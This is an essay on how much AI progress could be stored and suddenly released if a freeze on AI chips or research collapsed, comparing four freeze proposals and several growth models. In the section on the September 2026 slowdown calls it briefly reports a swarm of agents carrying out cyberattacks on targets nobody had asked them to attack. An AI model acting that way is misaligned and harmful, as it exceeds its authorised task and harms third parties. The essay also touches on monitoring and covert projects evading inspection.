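# Overhang and catch-up after an AI hardware or research freeze collapses

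## What drives AI progress and what a freeze would stop

An AI freeze is an enforced halt to progress in AI chips, AI algorithms, or both. Several researchers and campaigners have proposed one, lasting from a few years to several decades, because they think companies are learning to build powerful AI faster than anyone is learning to control it. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would halt, but any such freeze could collapse if a government pulled out, or if a secret project got so far that nobody else saw a reason to hold back.

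Critics of a freeze fear an overhang, meaning a gap between the capability AI has and the capability someone could reach quickly if the restriction vanished. On that view, ten years of suppressed progress might arrive in one. But a freeze could also leave little to restart, because idle chip factories lose their staff and suppliers, and research groups break up. Which outcome is likelier depends on what the freeze stopped, and so on what makes AI improve.

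### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

An AI company that wants a better model can use more chips or better methods. Most do both.

Compute is the amount of computation available for AI, which depends on the number of chips and how fast each one runs. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The number of chips and their speed are both rising. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The compute in those shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

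Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It rises as researchers find better model designs, training recipes and data. A lab that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can reproduce last year's model with half the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one.

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP this year. Next year it has twice the compute, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third as much for the same result. The new model then performs as if the lab had spent 6 × 10^24 FLOP using this year's methods. Freezing only one input would slow this growth a great deal but not stop it. The yearly gain would still be threefold if only the chips were frozen and twofold if only the research were. Over five years at these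 invented rates, effective compute would grow 7,776-fold without a freeze, 243-fold with only the chips frozen, and 32-fold with only the research frozen.

The sum treats the two inputs as independent, but they are not quite independent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this dependence in a model of an AI system's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete. In the model, time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also contributes to algorithmic progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this the paper derives that the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other. If so, a freeze on chips alone would also slow algorithmic progress, and the 243-fold gain in the example would be far too high. But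 the model excludes by assumption a case that worries many people, in which AI systems make runaway improvements to their own software on a fixed stock of chips. The experimental support for the model is also limited.

### Current rates of growth

Compute is the easier of the two to measure, because companies report chip sales and spending. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, on an index that also accounts for chips' memory and how quickly they pass data to one another. The leading companies are expanding faster than the total. Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and related infrastructure in all of 2023, and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026.

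Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it had been rising about threefold a year in language models. That was the standard figure for a while, but it describes a period that is now over. Newer measurements show faster change, but each mixes algorithmic efficiency with something else.

One of them is the price of a fixed level of performance. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost a small fraction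 of a cent. These are prices for running a model, not training one. Cheaper chips account for some of the drop but not most of it, since the price of thought has been falling six times faster than the price of compute. Better methods presumably explain much of the rest. The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that include yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

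The other new measurement is of pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. More compute and better algorithms both lower loss, so the figure is closer to a measure of effective compute than of either input. The data also come from only one company, and the period of faster decline covers less than a year.

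The reason AI progress sped up matters for anyone considering a freeze. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds that progress across the industry sped up from about the summer of 2026 mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A forum user, gw, proposes a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, the gains from two years of ordinary research and a stock of underused compute arrived together within five or six months. If that is right, OpenAI's experience is a small, accidental example of overhang in which the delayed progress arrived quickly. gw offers this only as a baseline hypothesis against which to test other explanations. OpenAI also kept all its researchers and chips at work in the meantime, which a real freeze might not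 allow.

### What the four main proposals would stop

The simplest proposal, a February 2026 call for a hardware moratorium, targets only chips. It would end the production and sale of new AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres to train models. Governments would enforce it through agreements covering chip factories, or fabs, and through export controls on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Existing chips would keep running and research on algorithms would continue, so compute would level off while algorithmic efficiency kept rising. The rationale is that nobody can stop ideas from spreading and that a data centre is fairly easy to hide, while a fab that costs over $20 billion is not.

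An April 2026 proposal to dismantle the chip supply chain would go further and take away compute that already exists. Governments would shut the most advanced fabs and much of the industry that equips them, and would remove the AI chips now in data centres. They could compensate the companies and pay a premium to people who handed in chips that the authorities had missed. Afterwards they might have to monitor former chip engineers in case some of them secretly started again. This would undo about a decade of progress in AI hardware and, according to the proposal, do little harm to ordinary phones and laptops. The proposal does not ban algorithm research, but researchers would have far fewer machines to test ideas on.

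The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took four or five times as much compute to train, and neither was at the very front of the field when the draft was published. Companies would therefore have to train new models with less compute than they had already used, while people could go on using existing models.

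A training cap of this kind becomes less effective as methods improve, because the same 10^24 FLOP can train a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is one reason their draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft also bans research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce both bans. Authorities would locate existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the fab. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The MIRI draft therefore restricts algorithmic progress and the size of training runs, but it leaves the world with its chips and the means to make more during a halt that could last for decades.

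*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, reverses the priorities of the hardware moratorium. The forecasting group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the detailed scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centres that each side could audit. Companies could keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which both governments would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop rising at about the level of the best human minds, and AI systems of that level would spend years working on how to make smarter systems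 safe.

Compute would keep growing under Plan A, which Semafor described as a pause of a couple of years. In its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, another research group, interprets the plan as stopping software progress from about 2030 while total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The stop on software is only partial, because companies could still study new algorithms if they made them public. An international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

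### The calls to slow down in September 2026

No government has adopted any of these proposals, and no AI freeze is in force anywhere. But the heads of the largest AI companies now say publicly that progress is too fast.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow how fast it makes models more capable. He cited the speed-up from AI building AI and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX had written "Dario is right", Sam Altman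 of OpenAI had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the direction while noting that the details needed work.

None of them was asking for a freeze. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and he hoped to gain perhaps a year or two. His follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders came much closer to asking for a freeze, pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

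President Trump rejected the idea within about a day. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces". All the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to a statement in CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive, and judged major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

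Competition with China was the main argument against slowing down. Trump said America had to stay ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Xi Jinping was in New Delhi that same weekend, promoting a China-led open-source AI network to developing countries. The worry about China has some merit, and even advocates of a halt partly accept it. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei also says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead.

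The government and AI companies have since taken some steps, all short of a freeze. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has encouraged companies to take in outside evaluators. Amodei welcomed both. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concedes that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in early December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent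 research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. For example, loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

Pacing of this sort would let fabs and researchers keep working. A true freeze would stop at least some of that work, which makes the effects of its collapse harder to assess, because the freeze could either store up danger or destroy capacity. For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI, about five times faster. Forethought concludes from this that if the deal broke down in 2033, with 100 times the compute, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take about two weeks. Under the April proposal, the chips would be gone and the fabs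 shut, so a government that withdrew would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything dangerous.

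## What overhang means and what each kind of freeze stores

"Overhang" has several meanings in writing about AI, and people who disagree about it are sometimes talking about different things. The most usable definition comes from Zach Stein-Perlman in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. He defines overhang as the extent to which leading AI companies could quickly make their systems more capable, chiefly by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules let them. He therefore suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute.

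Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, and one company owns enough chips to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in three months. The overhang is three orders of magnitude. If the company would first need five years to build data centres, there is little or no overhang, however large a model it wants to train.

Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), describes overhang as the difference between the capabilities AI has because of a pause and those it could have if the pause had never happened, or ended completely. The size of that difference can depend on which of the two conditions is used. A world that never paused would have ten more years of new fabs, trained researchers and revenue than a world coming out of a ten-year freeze, which would have only what survived it. AI in the world that never paused could be far beyond anything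 a company could build in the first year after the freeze, and only what a company could build in that year can arrive as a sudden jump.

Training compute also leaves out better methods that researchers know about but a treaty forbids them to use. They can use these methods to raise capability the day the treaty fails, without more chips. Effective compute is a better unit because it counts both hardware and methods, so ten times the chips and methods ten times as efficient make two orders of magnitude. An overhang does no harm while the restriction holds. According to Stein-Perlman, a freeze leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and only if progress can then largely catch up.

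### The older meaning

"Overhang" first referred to hardware getting ahead of software. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) what would follow if chips became cheap and plentiful long before anyone worked out how to write human-level AI. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the result a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider audience. In this version, software lags because programmers are slow to work it out, not because a government forbids anything. When the right program arrives, there are already enough machines to run a vast number of copies at great speed.

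Something like this happened with language models. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. The same sort of chip turned out to be good at training language models, and factories could switch between chip designs fairly easily, so AI companies could take over an industry that gamers had paid for.

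The older meaning of overhang is about running AI and the newer one is about training it, but they are related. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post notes that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 chips to train and that a copy probably runs on about eight, so the machines that trained it could run about 1,250 copies. By the commenter's rule of thumb, a model three times larger takes nine times as much compute to train and three times as much to run, so the cluster that trained it could run 3,750 copies. A training cap does not remove this capacity, so if someone broke the cap once and produced a dangerous model, the machines to run many copies of it would already be available.

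### Unused products and followers

AI could stop improving today and still change the economy for years. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, made this point in an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and credited it to the business professor Ethan Mollick. It is probably true, but this effect isn't overhang, because hospitals and law firms can keep adopting existing models throughout a freeze and would have no reason to adopt them faster when it ended.

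A ban on releasing products, by contrast, would let companies keep training models and, as Stein-Perlman notes, keep learning how to make more powerful ones. When the ban ended, a company could release several years' worth of finished models at once. This would be close to a pure case of overhang, though none of the main proposals works this way.

The speed with which a follower catches a leader is also poor evidence of how fast companies would catch up after a global freeze. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company could make up the American lead in around six months. It could do so partly because the Americans have already shown what works. Followers can read the leader's papers, study its products and hire its staff. After a global freeze there is no leader to copy, so the first company to train a model a thousand times larger than any before has to make all the mistakes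 itself. The exception is if a secret project kept working through the freeze and its methods leaked, since others could then copy them.

A freeze can still affect which developers are competing when it ends. If it caps the size of training runs, the leaders must stop at the cap, and everyone else can catch up to it. Stein-Perlman counts this as a drawback of training caps, separate from overhang.

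### The catch-up and delay models

Stein-Perlman offers two deliberately simple models of what follows a pause. Let C(t) be the capability AI would have at time t with no freeze, and let the freeze last T years. In the catch-up model, capability returns to C(t) soon after the freeze ends. In the delay model, progress resumes from where it stopped at its old rate, so capability is C(t − T) from then on.

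On a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, both curves are flat during the freeze. When the freeze ends, the catch-up curve rises almost vertically to the original trend line and then follows it. The delay curve returns to its original slope but stays T years behind that line permanently.

At the invented rates used earlier, effective compute grows sixfold a year. Suppose a freeze stops all of that growth for five years. Under the catch-up model, effective compute jumps 7,776-fold soon after the collapse. Under the delay model, it rises sixfold in the first year, as in any other year. If companies instead recover half of the lost five years at once, the jump is 6^2.5, or about 88-fold, which is roughly one per cent of the full jump because growth compounds. So failing to recover even a moderate part of the lost time makes a collapse far less abrupt, though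 an 88-fold jump is still large.

Stein-Perlman thinks the answer is somewhere in the middle but does not know where. One way to approach the question is to ask how good a model would have been if a company had somehow done a training run as big as GPT-4's in 2018. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then compute was the main thing missing, and a company freed from a cap could leap ahead by using the chips it had. If it would have been much worse, then what was missing was five years of accumulated know-how.

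There are good reasons to doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a freeze. A team does a 10^28 FLOP training run better if it did a 10^27 FLOP run the year before, and some algorithmic improvements appear, or become worthwhile, only at large scale. Better models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue for bigger models, attracting researchers and investors, generating user data, and helping to write the next model's code. A freeze interrupts all this, and ending it does not restore the lost years of revenue and experience.

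The delay model errs the other way by assuming that fabs, researchers and investors survive the freeze unchanged. Heninger thinks AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all. Venture capital might return quickly, but students who chose another career during a long ban would not, and new ones take years to train. A badly run-down industry could therefore restart from a lower point and progress more slowly than the delay model predicts.

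How much of each model applies depends on which inputs kept growing while the freeze was in force.

### A training cap

A cap on training runs lets nearly everything else continue. Companies keep buying chips, and Nvidia and its rivals keep improving them. Researchers keep finding better methods and testing them on models below the limit. The largest run stays the same size, but the best permitted model still improves as methods do. Experience with very large runs is about the only thing that decays. Stein-Perlman considers such a cap the most central example of a policy that might create an overhang, and that seems right.

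The largest estimate of such an overhang comes from a forum comment. The post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* (2024) disputes the idea that progress would spring back after a pause, and a commenter named Logan replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card was four times better than the RTX 3090 at running AI models, so three more similar generations would give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times as much compute for the same money. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so Logan multiplied this by at least another 64. Logan also assumed that companies would be willing to double their spending on the largest run each year, which gives a further factor of eight. The product is 32,768, so the first big training run after the pause could use some 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

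This is too high, because a pause can hardly store more progress than would have happened without one. Logan's factors amount to 32-fold growth a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update to a well-known model of AI progress, used Epoch AI's figures to estimate that effective compute was actually growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 1,728-fold in three years.

Most of the excess comes from the hardware. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020 and the 4090 in 2022, so a fourfold gain took two years. At that rate, three years would bring an eightfold gain, not 64-fold. For algorithms, the threefold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 gives 27-fold over three years, not 64-fold. With these corrections the product is 8 × 27 × 8, which is 1,728 again. The exact match is a coincidence, but both calculations give an overhang of a little over three orders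 of magnitude after three years, which is alarming even without the extra factor of 19. Algorithms have probably improved faster since 2024, which would raise the figure somewhat.

The post's author had a different objection, which also applies to the corrected number. The growth rates reflect AI companies' strong demand for chips, research and staff. A cap on training runs would weaken that demand, so chipmakers would invest less in better chips and new factories. The author cited the 2023 chip shortage as evidence, since manufacturers that expand cautiously in a boom would presumably be even more cautious if their biggest customers had to stop growing.

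Logan answered that Nvidia also sells to gamers, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep rising. Another commenter thought people would stop entering the field only if a pause lasted at least five years and everyone expected it to continue. Logan's argument about demand has grown stronger since then, because capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026 and a training cap would not restrict that use. Companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and could switch many of those chips to training if the cap collapsed.

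Heninger points out that jet engines kept improving whether or not anyone was building cars to break the land speed record, because such cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines. AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so the more of that demand a freeze removes, the less the chips will improve while it lasts. A cap on training alone removes a fairly small part of that demand.

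### A hardware freeze while research continues

Ending the production of AI chips removes the hardware factor from Logan's calculation, since there are no new generations of chip. It also removes most of the spending factor, because extra money cannot buy chips that nobody makes. A government could still pool existing chips for one enormous run, but it could also do that during a hardware freeze, so the end of the freeze would add nothing.

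A hardware freeze stores much less algorithmic progress than a training cap does. Researchers keep improving their methods, and companies can use each improvement immediately. Three years of threefold gains a year still multiply to 27-fold, but companies use those gains in better products along the way, so little is left to be released when the freeze ends. Some ideas might wait untested for lack of chips, and a government that combined the hardware freeze with a training cap would store most of the 27-fold gain.

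While the fabs are idle, compute stays level or falls as old chips fail, and chip-making skill decays. If the freeze collapses, companies can quickly do little that they could not do the day before, because they first have to restart the fabs. By Stein-Perlman's measure, the overhang is close to zero, even if AI has become far more capable since the freeze began.

A small overhang does not make a hardware freeze safe, because AI might accelerate while it was still in force. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a standard economic formula for research that uses both compute and labour. In its usual form, the pace of progress is

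[a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where C is compute, L is research labour, whether human or AI, and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is negative, neither can replace the other entirely. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and AI systems supply unlimited research labour. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, and only the compute term remains. With equal weights, the pace of progress is (1/2)^(−5), or 32, times the original. Forethought gives the ceiling as about 30.

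If compute is this important to research, a fixed stock of chips limits AI-driven progress to about 30 times its present speed. That limit is not very comforting, because a year of progress at today's pace would take 12 days. The figure assumes an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, so any real acceleration would be slower. Even so, a hardware freeze protects better against a jump after it collapses than against one while it lasts.

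### A research freeze while chips multiply

Plan A instead holds back software while the stock of chips grows. Tom Davidson of Forethought compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study it from. The compute may help researchers make AI safe, but it would also make an intelligence explosion much faster if the deal between America and China broke down.

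Plan A assumes that the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or fivefold, from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies it by about 100. Growth continues at the same rate for one more year, then slows to around 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 60%, until 2040. This multiplies the stock by about 100 again, so in 2040 it is about 10,000 times as large as in 2030.

At the AI Futures Project's rate of a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, an intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster with 100 times the compute and 625 times faster with 10,000 times the compute. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

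Compute might not grow that fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario from 2025, projected growth of 2.25-fold a year to the end of 2027. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in the year to November 2026. If that rate continued from 2030 to 2033, the stock would rise 18-fold instead of 100-fold, and the explosion would run about seven times faster instead of 25. A year's progress would then take about seven weeks. Plan A assumes a higher rate because, in its scenario, AI and robots are already doing much of the world's work in the 2030s, and the economy could double every year.

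The estimate of fivefold speed per tenfold compute is less certain. In the August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster, and 100 times the compute about ten times faster. At that rate a year becomes five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. If compute also grows at the slower rate, it becomes about three months in 2033. So the answer for 2033 is between two weeks and three months, depending on how fast compute grows and how much it speeds up research. Nobody knows either number well, and the answer for 2040 is even more uncertain.

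Some parts of research also take time no matter how many chips are available. A commenter on the Forethought critique gives the example of an experiment that takes a week. More compute allows more experiments in that week, but researchers can't use the results to plan the next round until the week is over. Another commenter thinks that AI systems would be slow to learn truly new skills, because each skill needs a new round of training, and that this would delay research even if the AI produced ideas 100 times faster than people.

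Suppose a tenth of the original year, about 36 days, is spent on waiting that compute cannot shorten. The explosion then takes 50 days if everything else runs 25 times faster, and still takes 37 days if everything else runs 625 times faster. AI systems might find ways around many such delays, but to compress a year into 14 hours they would have to get around practically all of them at the first attempt, so the 600-fold figure is best read as an upper limit.

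The calculation could understate the effect of the extra chips, because it assumes a year-long explosion would have happened anyway and divides up that year. If a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion in 2030, there is no year to divide. The extra chips might then make possible, by 2040, an explosion that could not have happened before the deal.

Davidson's tinder also includes software. The published algorithms that Plan A's consortium forbids would still be available, so any government that abandoned the deal could start using all of them almost at once. More governments would also be in a position to try. Before the deal, America has about 80% of the world's compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040 in Plan A, their shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, and the total is 10,000 times larger.

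A stricter ban on all AI research would prevent a stock of forbidden methods from building up. Algorithms would stop improving and research skills would fade, but the number of chips would keep growing. Plan A keeps researchers in practice, which helps safety work but also adds to the overhang.

The AI Futures Project largely accepts the criticism. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's co-authors concedes that the extra compute could easily make a breakdown more dangerous than never having slowed down. The case for building it anyway is that some progress has to continue so that capable AI systems can help with safety research, and that progress through chips is easier to police than progress through algorithms. Inspectors can count and guard chips, but algorithms are information and would leak to secret projects.

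Plentiful compute also lets companies use safer methods that need more computation, which the co-author calls a safety tax. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips. Under Plan A, each side would be ready to destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down, so that the world returned to roughly the compute it had before the deal.

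That reply depends heavily on the destruction happening. If it failed in 2033, the dispute would be over whether a year shrinks to two weeks or three months, and both are too short for a government to do much.

Davidson's 600 and Logan's 32,000 don't conflict, because they measure different things. Logan estimated how much larger a training run could be after three years, and Davidson estimated how much faster AI-run research could go after ten. But much of both figures comes from chips that manufacturers keep making during the freeze. If chip production stopped too, Davidson's compute calculation would have nothing to multiply, and Logan's would include only gains from algorithms.

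### Both frozen

When governments freeze both chips and research, neither of these main inputs to AI grows openly. Fabs lose their skilled workers and research groups break up. But work in other fields continues, and some of what it produces would help anyone restarting AI.

Money is the most obvious example. An economy growing at 3% a year is about a third larger after a decade, which on its own changes little. A greater willingness to spend could make much more difference, particularly if a collapse set off a race between governments. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimated that a national project could manage a training run around 500 times larger than any to date, and 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. That estimate assumes the project can buy chips from a working industry. After a full freeze, a government would have to spend the money on fabs first, and it could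 not buy ten years of manufacturing experience outright.

The power stations and grid connections built for data centres would also outlast the freeze and be useful to a restarted industry. Other users would probably have taken much of the electricity by then, though a determined government could take it back. The power would save time only for those who already had chips.

Consumer electronics also matter, since the last AI boom started on gaming chips. Phones, laptops and consoles would keep improving unless the freeze covered them too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) estimates that the total compute in consumer hardware, at current growth rates, would double in the mid-2030s. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, far less than the four that Plan A would add. Consumer chips are also scattered among millions of owners and hard to combine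 for training. The consumer business would contribute more to the overhang by keeping factories and engineers at work, as long as the freeze let them make fairly advanced chips.

Discoveries in neighbouring sciences could also accumulate during a freeze, though their value to AI would be harder to measure. One commenter on the 2024 post argued that the most dangerous advance would be a much better AI architecture, and that studying neurons was a clear path to one. Even if a government closed AI labs, banning the study of the brain would be absurd, and mathematicians and statisticians would keep finding results that apply to machine learning. In most years this work would probably add nothing useful to AI, but a single discovery could be worth several orders of magnitude, and nobody would know how much until the freeze ended and someone tried it.

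Secret work is the most worrying of these because it combines the inputs everyone else has given up. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) notes that no pause can stop every covert project and that the risk grows the longer the pause lasts. In *Five counterintuitive insights*, a Plan A co-author gives the team's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The estimate assumes Plan A, under which inspectors track nearly all new chips, so a different freeze could allow more or less.

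A secret team with half a per cent as many chips as the declared stock would need algorithms 200 times more efficient to match the effective compute of that stock running on the old methods. If the team improved its algorithms threefold a year, it would get there in just under five years. But a small team with so little hardware for experiments could not sustain the pace of a whole industry. At 1.5-fold a year it would need 13 years, which is still well within the length of some proposed freezes.

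Only the secret project would have this kind of overhang. When the freeze collapsed, it would be years ahead of most companies, which would be starting again with old chips and few experienced researchers. The table compares this case with the other three.

| Freeze | What grows | What stays level | What decays | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Chips, methods, willingness to spend | Size of the largest training run | Experience of very large runs | Large: roughly three orders of magnitude after three years, at the growth rates of the early 2020s |
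| Hardware freeze, research continues | Algorithmic efficiency, and capability with it | Number and speed of AI chips | Chip-making skill, ageing chips | Small, because companies use new methods as they find them |
| Research freeze, chips multiply | Compute, plus forbidden methods if researchers may still study them | Methods in use | Research skill, if the ban is strict | Large: about two orders of magnitude of compute by 2033 and four by 2040 under Plan A |
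| Both frozen | Capital, power supply, ordinary electronics, neighbouring sciences, secret work | Declared AI chips, published AI methods | Chip-making skill, research teams | Small for most parties, possibly large for a secret project |

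## Whether research ideas pile up when they cannot be tested

The argument that a hardware freeze would create only a small overhang depends on companies using each new method as soon as someone finds it. They cannot do that with a method that needs more chips than the freeze allows. Such methods might go unused for years and then all come into use once new chips arrived. A research ban, by contrast, stops people from looking for new methods at all. After it collapses, the pace of progress depends on how much of the research effort remains to restart.

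### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method reduces training compute by the same factor at every scale, so a design that halves the compute needed for a small model would also halve it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions produced the gain.

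They first ran ablations, experiments that swap one modern part of a model for an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They used a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Most parts made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order made training 1.44 times as efficient, and a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, made it 1.67 times as efficient. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

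The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate improvements since the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, would give a 21.7-fold gain, but the complete modern model was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including published estimates for better data and two other inventions that the team did not test raises this to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000.

The team found much of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. Extra compute improves a Transformer faster than it improves an LSTM. By the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. At about 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain.

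The other innovation whose benefit grows with scale corrected how labs divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed in the Chinchilla work that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two methods perform about equally well at modest scale, but at the 2023 budget the newer one was 3.7 times as efficient.

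Adding the gains that do not depend on scale brings the total to 3,360-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, a decade of better algorithms might yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that chips would make under Moore's law over the same period.

The totals are fragile because the largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extend the curves across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference in slope between the two designs is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to about 36,000. In both cases, the two scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain. The experiments include methods only up to 2023, so they don't cover later advances in reinforcement learning.

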